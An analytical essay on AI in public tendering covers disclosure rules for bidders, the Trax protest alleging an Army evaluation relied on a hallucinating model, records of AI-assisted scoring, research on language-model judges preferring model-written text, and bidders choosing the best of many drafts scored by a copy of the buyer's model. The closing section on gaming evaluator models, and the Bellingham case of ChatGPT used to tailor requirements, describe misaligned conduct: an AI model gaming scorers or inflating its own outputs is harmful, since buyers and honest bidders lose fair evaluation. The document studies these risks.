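Soon after the first note came out, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argued in *Did you use AI to write this tender?* that the UK questions expose buyers to legal challenge in two ways. A buyer that lets the answers influence its assessment may be relying on irrelevant information, and one that checks AI-assisted bids more thoroughly than others may be treating bidders unequally.

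Suppose two firms each claim twelve completed hospital projects. One declares that it used AI, so the buyer checks its list, finds two projects that do not exist and rejects the bid. The other declares no AI use, and nobody discovers that it invented three. The buyer did not score the answers about AI use, but they still determined who won the contract. Sanchez-Graells argues that buyers have no reason to trust a bidder's claims merely because a person wrote them.

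He also doubts the note's comparison between AI and hired bid writers, because buyers do not ask about bid writers. A small firm's outside writer may use AI without telling the firm, while a large company can employ in-house writers without attracting suspicion. He proposes instead that every bidder confirm that its bid is accurate and reflects what it can deliver, and that buyers actually use their existing powers to exclude firms that negligently mislead them.

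He thinks the note's guidance on AI in the delivery of the contract is too weak. If AI will do part of the work, it affects how well the supplier meets the requirements, so the buyer should evaluate it openly. The Umbrian case supports him. Dussmann's plans for AI were relevant to five scored criteria, and an answer "for information only" would have been of little use to the panel or to Romeo.

The case for disclosure is that it helps buyers decide which bids to check. Malik, in *Use of AI in public tenders*, calls the UK approach pragmatic given the known unreliability of AI-generated information, since buyers can follow up with questions and requests for documents. (She describes disclosure as a requirement, although the government calls the disclosure questions optional.) Language models sometimes invent plausible projects and references, and buyers cannot verify every sentence of every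 bid. If AI-assisted bids contain more false claims, it is reasonable to check those bids first.

But disclosure helps a buyer target extra checks only if the answers separate risky bids from safe ones. Suppose 80 of 100 bids were written with some help from a model, roughly the share in Loopio's survey. If everyone answers honestly, the buyer gives extra checks to 80 bids instead of 100, a saving of only a fifth. If half the users say no, the buyer gives extra checks to 40 bids and skips them for the other 60, two thirds of which also had help from a model. Sanchez-Graells's position is therefore the stronger one, at least for questions about drafting.

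### What the answers can reveal

Bidders who declare that they used no AI may be wrong without knowing it. Furcolo describes a designer who uses software to extract the requirements from a tender document and a writing assistant to rephrase part of a report, then declares in good faith that no AI was involved. The EU's legal definition of an AI system is broad enough to include many functions of everyday programs. Furcolo considers the Italian declaration largely unverifiable at the bidding stage, because no standard tool can establish whether, or how much, AI contributed to a text. FAIR's detection software therefore looks like a poor basis for excluding bidders.

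The rules also give firms little incentive to disclose anything useful. Under the UK note, answering "yes" may bring extra scrutiny and answering "no" brings none, so a firm with something to hide will be tempted to answer "no". Under FAIR, the risk lies in failing to disclose, so the safe course is to attach the same paragraph to every bid, stating that the firm used a named chatbot for drafting and that experienced staff reviewed the output. Once every firm does this, the buyer learns almost nothing from the disclosures.

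Even a truthful disclosure would not reveal gaming, because the same paragraph could come from a firm that used a model to correct its grammar or from one that had a model score thirty versions of each answer and submitted the highest-scoring one. A buyer could ask specifically about mock scoring, but Loopio found that many bidders already do it, and companies held mock evaluations with human reviewers long before they used models. The practice is often a good way to find a missing answer.

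Furcolo proposes checking records of the work. Large building projects often use building information modelling, in which designers share a digital model and the software logs versions, checks and approvals. If a design appears in one step with no revisions, a claim of careful human control looks weak. He accepts that these records are useful mainly after the award and help much less with a written report. They also would not catch gaming, because the revision history of the firm with thirty versions would look like evidence of careful human control.

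Shared drafting tools look easier, since FAIR and the Italian form for professionals both require names. But ChatGPT is so common that a match means little. Suppose five bidders all use AI and each independently has a 57% chance of using ChatGPT, the share in Loopio's survey. The probability that at least two of them name it is

1 − 0.43⁵ − 5 × 0.57 × 0.43⁴ ≈ 0.89

For a tool that only 2% of firms use, the same calculation gives about 0.4%, so two bidders who both name it would deserve a closer look. They may have hired the same consultant, though, and colluding firms could leave the tool out of their disclosures. Different product names can also hide a shared base model, as with ChatGPT and Copilot. To find out whether bidders depend on the same model, a buyer would have to ask for the underlying model and version, which many small firms could not supply.

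The answers might be more useful when combined. A government that collected them from thousands of tenders could see which tools bidders in a trade use most and test whether bids written with the same tool resemble one another, though false answers would make the results less reliable.

The follow-up checks in the UK note and FAIR are more promising for choosing a supplier than the questions that trigger them. The buyer can interview the proposed site manager about how she would keep a hospital ward open during the work, and can phone a past client to confirm that a project exists. Neither check requires knowing who wrote the proposal, so the buyer can apply both equally to every bidder still in contention. A buyer with hundreds of bids would have to limit the checks to the few that could still win and announce this in the tender documents.

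## Challenges to AI-assisted scoring in the United States

Disclosure rules require bidders to say whether a language model helped write their bids, and American bidders have begun to ask buyers the same question about their evaluations. The best-known dispute concerns a contract worth about $450 million for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range, a military test site in New Mexico. The losing bidder, Trax International, alleges that a language model invented a flaw in its proposal. The Army admits that its evaluators were wrong about the flaw, but nobody has established that a model was involved.

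### The White Sands award

The Army opened the tender in May 2025 and received three bids, including one from Trax and one from Southwest Range Services, the joint venture that already held the contract. The Army did not add up points. An evaluation board listed each proposal's strengths and weaknesses and gave ratings such as "Good" or "Outstanding". A senior official then decided whether the better proposal was worth its higher price. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out the results. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which also hears complaints from losing bidders.)

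| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Price | $420.0m | $449.4m |

The two firms tied on past performance and on the use of small businesses. The official judged Southwest Range's proposal technically superior and worth the extra $29.4 million. His decision was consistent with the tender documents, which gave the non-price criteria together significantly more weight than price.

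The evaluators assigned Trax a single weakness, for how it would fit the existing staff into its organisation. They thought Trax planned to mirror the range's own structure. Trax protested to GAO that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section contained no such plan. The Army conceded the mistake but called it harmless.

GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026, in a decision that does not mention AI. The official had listed the weakness when he compared the bids, but did not mention it when he explained why Southwest Range was better. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, which counted for much less than management and staffing.

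### What one weakness could change

In late July, Trax took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims and asked it to order a new evaluation and award decision. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Trax argues that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the award would have changed without the weakness, given the price difference of $29.4 million.

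Whether GAO's conclusion is right depends on how much more the official would have paid for Southwest Range's technical lead. If he valued the lead at $31 million, and the weakness accounted for $2 million of that, removing the weakness would reduce the lead's value to $29 million. That is less than the price difference, so Trax would win. If he valued the lead at $60 million, removing the weakness would not change the result. Officials do not have to write down such a figure, so GAO had to infer the answer from his explanation. Its conclusion looks right on that evidence, since Southwest Range would still lead by five significant strengths to one.

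Trax has a better argument about the rest of the evaluation. It says that the official simply adopted the board's findings, and that the Army's records do not show whether a board member or an AI tool identified Southwest Range's strengths. If a model drafted the board's report, the one admitted error casts some doubt on the other 14 findings.

However, GAO did compare several of those findings with the proposals and found them reasonable. For example, the board had praised Southwest Range for its short chain of command. The proposals support that finding, whether a person or an AI drafted it. Southwest Range's organisation chart has every main department reporting directly to the programme manager, while Trax's has several reporting through a deputy.

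This kind of check is much less likely to catch a strength the board overlooked, because an omission leaves no false sentence in the record. To win on an omission, Trax would have to show that its proposal was nearly identical to its rival's on that point and that only the rival got credit. If a model summarised the proposals and left out one of Trax's strengths, Trax might never find out.

### The evidence that a model was involved

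In its complaint, Trax calls the weakness "a classic AI hallucination", meaning something plausible that a model made up, and alleges that nobody on the board checked it. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports the Army's position that the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate proposals. Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did. The Army declined to comment on the litigation to Washington Technology.

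The public evidence of AI use is therefore fairly thin, consisting only of the nature of the error and the Army's failure to explain it. Since the proposal did mention mirroring once, the error looks more like a real phrase attached to the wrong topic than an invention. A language model can easily make that mistake, but so can a tired evaluator. Trax itself made a similar mistake when it told GAO that Southwest Range had offered to keep only 97% of the current staff. The 97% described the start of the previous contract in 2019, and the new proposal promised to keep everyone.

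A misread passage is weak evidence that evaluators used a model. Suppose they use one in 20% of evaluations, and that 30% of those contain a misread passage, compared with 15% of the rest. Of 100 evaluations, 6 would involve both a model and a misreading, and 12 would have a misreading but no model. Finding a misreading would raise the probability that a model was involved from 20% to 33%, so it would still be more likely that a person made the mistake unaided.

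No ruling in the case had appeared by early December 2026. Ira Rushing, a procurement lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, expects the most interesting information to come out if the case survives a motion to dismiss and Trax can demand documents about the Army's use of AI. Even if the case survives, Trax may not get those documents, because the court normally decides such cases on the agency's own file and needs a reason to look beyond it.

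### Salient CRGT and the problem of proof

An earlier protest came from Salient CRGT, which had lost an order for cloud services, part of the government's background-check system, to Omni Fed. Among many other complaints, Salient alleged that the buyer, a Defense Department agency, had improperly relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient's next filing did not address this reply. GAO therefore dismissed the allegation as abandoned in a footnote to *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), issued on 5 January.

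GAO did not determine whether the agency had used AI. The agency's reply does not rule it out, because human evaluators can assess a bid after reading a model's summary of it, or copy a model's list of weaknesses. Salient was in a weak position to pursue the point because it had bid $550 million against Omni's $472 million, and GAO concluded that even the highest possible ratings would not have given it a substantial chance of winning. Trax has a much better case for testing the issue, because its price was lower than the winner's and the Army admits making an error.

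In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm attributes Salient's retreat to a lack of evidence. GAO gives no reason for it, but Timm's explanation is plausible. A losing bidder gets a debriefing with its ratings and some reasons. If it protests, its lawyers can see more, under an order that protects the rival's secrets, but only what the agency put in the file. If an evaluator pastes a proposal into a chatbot and copies the answer into the report, the answer appears in the file under the evaluator's name. Only the evaluator knows that it came from a chatbot, and he or she has little reason to say so.

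Lawyers call the unapproved use of AI tools "shadow AI". National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) lists signs that losing bidders should look for, including repetitive wording, sudden changes of style, misstatements of the proposal and text resembling a prompt in an evaluator's notes. A leftover prompt would be close to proof, but the other signs are weak evidence because officials used stock phrases such as "lacked sufficient detail" long before chatbots existed.

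Official disclosure should make such investigation unnecessary. Two memos that the White House budget office issued in 2025 require civilian agencies to publish their uses of AI every year and to identify the "high-impact" ones, where a model's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies must disclose high-impact uses in the tender documents and manage their risks. Timm, who litigates bid protests for the law firm Burr & Forman, reviewed the 2026 lists and found more than 50 relevant AI uses in procurement and administration. Agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact, a system that handles claims and financial decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

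Timm thinks there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact. That goes a little too far for a tool that only looks for missing attachments. But the health department lists "Assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents" as not high-impact, and it is hard to see how a draft technical evaluation could have only a minor influence on an award. The memos exempt the Defense Department, so they would not have helped Trax or Salient.

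### The special operations notice

The few tender documents that do warn bidders about AI come from the exempt department. One of them, for a US Special Operations Command contract that allows orders to be placed as needs arise, states that the command may use AI to help review proposals. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes the notice, which lists summarising proposals, checking compliance and "highlighting areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk" as possible uses. Under the notice, government personnel will make all final evaluation judgments and award decisions.

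This is more disclosure than Trax or Salient got. But the notice reserves only the final judgment to officials, and at White Sands the list of strengths and weaknesses was almost the whole basis for the award. If a model highlights six strengths in one proposal and three in another, an official may start from an uneven comparison even though the final decision is theirs. It would be sensible for evaluators to write their own list first and then use the model's to find what they missed.

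More worryingly, the notice describes the tool as "an output-only system" whose report data "is not saved". There may be a good reason for this, since proposals contain trade secrets that bidders don't want on a software supplier's servers. But the agency could save the output in its own evaluation file, which already holds the proposals. Without that record, knowing that the command used AI would hardly help a bidder show that the AI got something wrong.

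### What the rules require

US agencies must evaluate bids on the criteria they announced, document their conclusions and keep records that can support the award if a losing bidder protests. The Baroni Center's *AI in Government Source Selection*, a 2026 article from George Mason University, draws these duties from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The award must also reflect the deciding official's independent judgment. These requirements apply when an evaluator uses AI, even though they don't mention it.

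GAO gives agencies leeway in how they follow their stated criteria. Timm describes a 2026 protest against an award by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which paid a 15% premium partly because the winner planned to keep documents up to date with Google's Gemini. The criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found that the plan was sufficiently connected to them. A protester who complains that a model gave credit for something irrelevant will therefore need a fairly obvious example.

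The requirement of independent judgment is harder to apply to a model. The rules have long allowed the deciding official to rely on reports by other people, and agencies routinely use contractors to support evaluations. An official who thinks carefully about a report that a model helped to draft seems no less independent than one who reads a contractor's report. But somebody on the board has to check each finding against the proposal. Otherwise, the official may be exercising independent judgment on false information.

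A protester normally has to show that an evaluation was unreasonable, so Rushing probably overstates agencies' burden in arguing that they now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed whatever the AI produced. A protester can also challenge a poorly explained evaluation without proving that AI was involved. In January 2026, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order after a protest by Eleit Technology because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for the court to review it (Perry 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*). Such challenges will work less well against evaluators who use language models heavily, since a model can produce pages of fluent explanation for any rating.

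As of 27 October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered the use of AI in bid evaluation. That day, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported calls for the council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, to set standards. In August, the procurement lawyer Alan Chvotkin had told the same outlet that tender documents should disclose whether the agency will use AI and for which tasks, and that agencies should state how people validated the results. He thinks it matters whether a model checks compliance or evaluates the proposal itself. Timm wants agencies to label procurement tools as high-impact, test them and train the staff who use them. The Baroni Center recommends starting with low-risk work, such as compliance checks and organising documents, and requiring documented human review of anything a model finds.

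A disclosure rule alone would probably lead agencies to put a standard sentence in every tender document, much as FAIR's clause is likely to lead bidders to do in their bids. Chvotkin himself expects agencies to reveal "a little bit, but not a lot". A duty to keep records would be more useful, because a court could then check what the agency discloses. Disclosing everything in advance also has a drawback, because a bidder who knows the exact model and instructions can test drafts of its bid against them. An agency could announce in the tender documents that it will use AI and give losing bidders the details after the award.

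### Bellingham's tailored requirements

Even a perfect record of the scoring would not show favouritism introduced before scoring began. The Bid Lab's *AI Bid Rigging* (2026) describes how a procurement employee in Bellingham, Washington, used ChatGPT to draft the requirements for a city contract, asking for very specific ones that would favour his preferred vendor. That vendor won the $2.7 million contract. The Bid Lab, a consultancy that helps firms bid, calls this bid rigging, although the buyer's own employee gamed the tender rather than a group of bidders.

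Officials have always been able to tailor requirements to a friend's product, but a language model makes this quicker because it can turn a vendor's marketing material into neutral-sounding specifications. An honest panel that applies the published criteria will then choose that product, and so will an unbiased evaluator model, probably more reliably. Checking whether the panel and the model agree would therefore not reveal the tailoring.

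The Bid Lab suggests searching rivals' websites for a tender's most specific requirements, and comparing the time allowed for bids with earlier tenders for the same work. These checks can raise suspicion, but a buyer sometimes has a good reason for an unusual requirement or a short deadline, and a demand for exactly twelve years of local experience might be clumsy drafting. The prompts are much better evidence, because a request to write requirements that only one vendor can meet is hard to explain innocently.

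### Records that would let a court check a score

The Baroni Center wants agencies to record how evaluators used a tool, what it produced, what they accepted or rejected, and how they reached their conclusions. For a language model, that means saving the full text the software sent it, including the instructions, criteria and proposal. The agency needs to save the proposal as the model received it, because tables and charts can disappear when software converts a file to plain text. If the software sends only selected passages, the agency needs to save those passages too.

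The file should also identify the exact model version and settings, since suppliers often update a model without changing the product's name. It should contain every output, including those evaluators discarded. Otherwise, an evaluator could run a proposal five times and keep only the score he preferred.

Such records would answer most of the questions in the Trax case. If the mirroring weakness appeared in a model's output before the board's draft, the model was the likely source. The saved input would show whether the model was given the relevant section, and the draft's history might show whether anyone corrected or questioned the finding. If the board used no AI, the logs of the Army's approved tools would support a denial, although they could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot on a phone.

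A court's expert could also run the same input through the same model a hundred times, since one repeat would prove little. If the weakness appeared in only 3 runs, the original was a fluke that a second run would probably have exposed. If it appeared in 90, the model consistently misread the proposal. The saved outputs matter more, because this test is possible only while the supplier still offers that version of the model.

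It is harder to record whether a person exercised judgment. Timestamps can expose the worst cases, since an evaluator who accepted 40 findings in two minutes cannot have checked them. Better evidence would be a provisional rating and a few notes that the evaluator wrote before seeing the model's output. Writing these takes some of the time the model is supposed to save, so agencies might require them only for the criteria that separate the leading bids.

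## Model screeners that prefer text written by the same model

A model that screens bids may show self-preference, a tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text from another source. A full record of prompts and outputs would help a court find a misread passage, but it would help much less with a slight preference for certain prose, because each mark could look reasonable on its own. To detect such a preference, researchers show a model two versions of the same offer and see which it picks. The closest parallel to tendering is hiring, where applicants write résumés with language models and employers screen them with language models.

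### The résumé experiment

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. They then showed the same model only the original and new summaries, in random order, and asked which candidate was stronger. Since both summaries described the same person, a screener with no bias toward either style would have picked each about half the time.

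After controlling for quality, Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, given two equally good summaries, would pick its own over the human one 91% of the time. They report this as a self-preference of 82%, the gap in percentage points between 91% and 9%. The gap was 79 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 72 for DeepSeek-V3 and 67 for GPT-4 Turbo. It was much smaller for small models, at 28 points for Mistral 7B and zero for the smallest Llama.

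One control was a regression that adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The other was a test in which 18 people compared pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The three models in this test kept choosing their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better. But each comparison had only three annotators with 30 pairs each.

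To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held five candidates in two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the screener chose four of the ten. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gains in fields such as sales and accounting. If 60% means they were chosen 1.6 times as often as the human-written versions, they took about 2.5 of the four places.

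In the main experiment, the model wrote its summary after reading the whole résumé, but the screener saw only the summaries, a weakness that the controls may not fully correct. In one published example, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person adds a degree, a second language, and work as a teacher and nursing aide. A human recruiter who saw only these two summaries might well pick GPT-4o's because it contains more evidence. In a follow-up test, the models instead polished the human summary without changing the candidate's experience. The preference generally shrank but did not disappear, and for some models it still exceeded 90 points, so extra facts cannot explain all of it.

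### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test that is closer to purchasing. Five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and saw each pair in both orders. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and each model wrote its advertisement from that list, which limited the facts it could add.

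The researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose between the descriptions without knowing the source of each. If people prefer the model's text as much as models do, it may simply be better. The table shows how often each group chose the model-written description.

| Description | Written by GPT-4: people | Written by GPT-4: models | Written by GPT-3.5: people | Written by GPT-3.5: models |
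|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, people mostly preferred the human advertisements, while the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. The gap is smaller for papers and films, where people liked GPT-4's text too. Only about six human assistants judged each category, so the figures for people are rough. The human texts were not careless work. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that they were real product listings, published abstracts and Wikipedia summaries, and that experts typically write the first two.

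### Its own text, or any model's text?

To exploit an evaluator model's preference for its own prose, a bidder has to find out which model the buyer uses, but if the evaluator favours model-written prose in general, almost any good drafting model will work.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the product, paper and film data to test whether models favour their own text over other models' text. He could compare the two because the same five models had written and judged the descriptions. On products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time on average, and another model's text over the human version 77.5% of the time. Across all three categories, the own-model advantage was 1.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. Żatuchin has a commercial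 interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

In the résumé experiment, GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to human ones by 82 points, but it preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points. Most of the 82-point gap therefore probably reflects a preference for model-written text in general rather than for GPT-4o's in particular, although Xu and colleagues did not test how often GPT-4o would pick DeepSeek's summaries over human ones.

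There seems to be a smaller effect within model families, meaning related models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers, 9,312 times in all. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, so comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look very biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all. The researchers therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The lift was about 7.6 points in both cases and averaged 6.7 points over the four families.

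Żatuchin's data cannot rule out a family effect of that size, because only two of his five models came from the same developer. Every choice in his data also included a human text, while Awuni and colleagues tested choices between texts by different models. An evaluator model will mostly face the second kind of choice in a tender where most bidders use drafting models.

### Scoring against criteria

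Tender evaluators usually mark each answer against criteria rather than choosing between pairs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this format on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge model decided whether an answer met each requirement on a list. Self-preference was clearly weaker than in pairwise choice but did not disappear. A buyer using a model to help with scoring should therefore avoid having it compare bids in pairs, as the panel in Umbria did by hand.

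A program could check some of the requirements, such as whether a text contains no commas or a piece of code passes a test. Even on these, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed requirement when the answer was their own. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved overall scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of models, while the two Claude models showed no excess leniency towards their own answers. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria about accuracy, so it is probably a greater problem for tender questions like "describe your approach to working with residents".

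Nobody appears to have published a test of self-preference on tender documents. The closest case is grant applications, where the Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to help identify weak ones, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). But *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used Swedish applications from 1994, all written by people, so it cannot show whether model-written ones would score higher. The effect found in the résumé experiment may be weaker for bids. Its texts were a few sentences long and its models date from 2024, whereas a bid may run to hundreds of pages and include prices, drawings and past contracts that have nothing to do with style.

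### Familiarity, recognition and clarity

The simplest explanation is familiarity, since a model assigns high probabilities to text that resembles its own output. Awuni and colleagues found that the judge gave each token a typical probability of about 50% in answers from its own family and 25% in answers from other families. When they added this probability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%. The result is consistent with models scoring text higher because it is predictable, but it doesn't prove this, since predictable text may also be easier to follow.

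The model may also recognise its own writing. Evidence that older models could do this was mixed, but current models do it easily. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Studies of 2024 models therefore can't rule out that recognition affects today's scores.

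A model may recognise AI-written text without scoring it higher, though. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes an experiment that switched the author labels on short texts. Models favoured texts labelled as human-written, and this bias was 2.5 times stronger than in people. A bidder who declares AI use could therefore lose marks if the declaration reaches the evaluator model. Buyers can prevent this by removing the declaration from the file given to the model.

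A screener may prefer text written by the same model because the text is clearer, rather than because the screener is biased. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs to hold the facts constant and measure quality independently, such as by human judgment or a test with a right answer. Even then, the cause may be unclear. A model that gets a maths problem wrong and then prefers its own answer to a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may not understand the problem.

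In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges really favour their own answers. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with one from a different model and asked again. If the judge still preferred the wrong answer, self-preference could not be the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons, such cases accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, especially in larger Qwen models.

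The same problem may explain the most extreme figure in Pombal and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass failed code when it had written the code itself. If GPT-5 misread the task when it wrote the code, it probably misread it again when it checked the result. In a tender, a bidder's drafting model may misunderstand a safety requirement, and an evaluator model with the same misunderstanding will then mark the answer as compliant, whether or not it prefers its own prose.

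The one relevant result from grant applications suggests that models judge clarity poorly. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in six British research proposals. The models readily noticed when a proposal no longer matched the aims of the funding, but largely missed damage to its clarity. Six proposals are weak evidence, but the result makes it less convincing that models just like clear writing.

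### Instructions, panels and rewriting

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and they had it vote with two small Llama models that showed little self-preference. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often the screener chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one.

| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Three-model vote |
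|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add, so buyers may as well include it, but it left most of the gap in place for two of the three models. The vote reduced the gap much more, but much of that reduction could have come from the small models voting at random. The large model's choice would then win 75% of the time, which would halve any preference it has and bring GPT-4o's from 82 to 41. The actual vote did somewhat better than that, but much of the difference may be noise. In a tender, random votes would also make the evaluator worse at spotting a better proposal.

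A panel of capable models from different developers is more sensible. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, with equal or better accuracy. Such a panel can offset each model's bias toward its own family, but not a bias that all its members share, which the product experiment suggests is the larger problem. Asking the judge to reason step by step does not reliably help, since Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

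A buyer could also have one model rewrite every proposal in the same style before scoring. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried this on pairs of answers, and self-preference fell by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin. But treating every text alike does not guarantee a neutral result, because rewriting can change the ranking for other reasons. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the presentation of both résumés in a pair in the same way and checked that the facts stayed the same. Depending on the model, 29% to 46% of the decisions changed. With one model, AI polish alone changed 40%. These were small open models, and some of the changes may be ordinary instability.

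Rewriting is also riskier in a tender than in an experiment, because a proposal contains promises. If "we will repair leaks within four hours" becomes "we will respond promptly to leaks", the bidder loses marks for a commitment it did make. The buyer would also be scoring text that the bidder never submitted, which would give a losing bidder good grounds to object.

### Two points for one bidder

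Suppose an evaluator model adds two points out of 60 to proposals in a style it favours. GPT-5 overrated its own medical answers by a similar proportion, four points out of 100. Without the bonus, bidder B beats bidder A by 88.4 to 88.0. If only A's proposal gets the bonus, A wins by 90.0 to 88.4, and B would have to cut its price from £1.10m to about £1.05m to win the contract back. That cut would take most of the profit from a firm that expected to earn 5% on the job. If only B gets the bonus, it can charge almost £1.18m and still win, compared with about £1.11m without the bonus.

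If two bids both get the bonus for model-written text, their ranking relative to each other doesn't change. So a preference for model-written text in general mainly hurts firms that write by hand. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this penalty a "gate tax". The tax is low for most bidders, because a chatbot subscription costs very little compared with a £1m contract. It is higher for a firm whose clients forbid it to put confidential material into a chatbot, or one that works in a language the models write badly.

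A preference for one model family would be harder for firms to adapt to, because they would have to know which model the buyer uses. If four families were equally likely, a firm would guess right a quarter of the time, and it can submit only one version. Knowing the model's name may not be enough, since Zhejiang's system uses Qwen, which any bidder can try, but the expert annotations that shaped its judgments are not public. Naming the model in the tender documents would put bidders on a more equal footing, but it would also make it easier to tailor bids to the model.

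Buyers can measure this bias before they use a model to score live bids. They could have models from several developers rewrite 30 answers from past tenders, then ask a specialist to confirm that the facts and promises are unchanged. If the evaluator model gives the rewritten answers two points more on average, a lead of less than two points may reflect style alone, and the buyer can have people who have not seen the model's marks rescore the leading bids.

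## Bidders that write for the evaluator model

An evaluator model may happen to score one bidder's style of prose higher, but a bidder can also search for whatever the model scores highly. The simplest way is to generate many versions of a proposal with a drafting model, score each with a model like the buyer's, and submit the highest-scoring one. Many of the bidders in Loopio's survey already have a model assess their proposals, and doing this sixteen times takes little more effort than doing it once. Bidders need no inside information, because the buyer publishes its criteria and anyone can rent the leading models.

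### Sixteen drafts

Suppose the buyer marks proposals out of 100, and the true quality of a bidder's drafts varies with a standard deviation of 3 points (roughly, a typical draft is 3 points better or worse than the average). The evaluator model also misjudges each draft, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors have nothing to do with quality, the standard deviation of the scores is

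√(3² + 4²) = 5

When scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft scores about 1.77 × 5 ≈ 8.8 points more than an average one. Real differences in quality make up 9/25 of the variance in scores, so they also make up 9/25 of the gain, or about 3.2 points. The other 5.6 points are scoring error, because choosing the highest score also favours drafts that were overrated.

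In the example of bidders A and B, quality carries 60 points, so a gain of 8.8 out of 100 is worth 5.3 points. If B alone drafts this way, it can charge about £1.30m and still beat A. If B's score reflected only the real improvement, the limit would be about £1.17m. The buyer could therefore pay up to £130,000 more because of scoring errors.

The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent. Drafts that one model writes from the same facts tend to resemble one another, so a bidder may need far more than 16 to get this much variation. The calculation also assumes that the buyer's model makes the same errors as the bidder's copy. A bidder can exploit a consistent bias towards a certain kind of answer, but not a lucky mark that would change on a second run.

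The gain shrinks if the copy is imperfect. If the copy and the buyer's model make errors of the same size, and those errors have correlation ρ, the expected gain with the buyer is 3.2 + 5.6ρ.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Gain on the bidder's copy | Gain with the buyer | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The last row also describes a human panel whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Such a panel credits the bidder only for the real improvement. If the copy is noisier, with errors of 8 points instead of 4, the real improvement falls to about 1.9.

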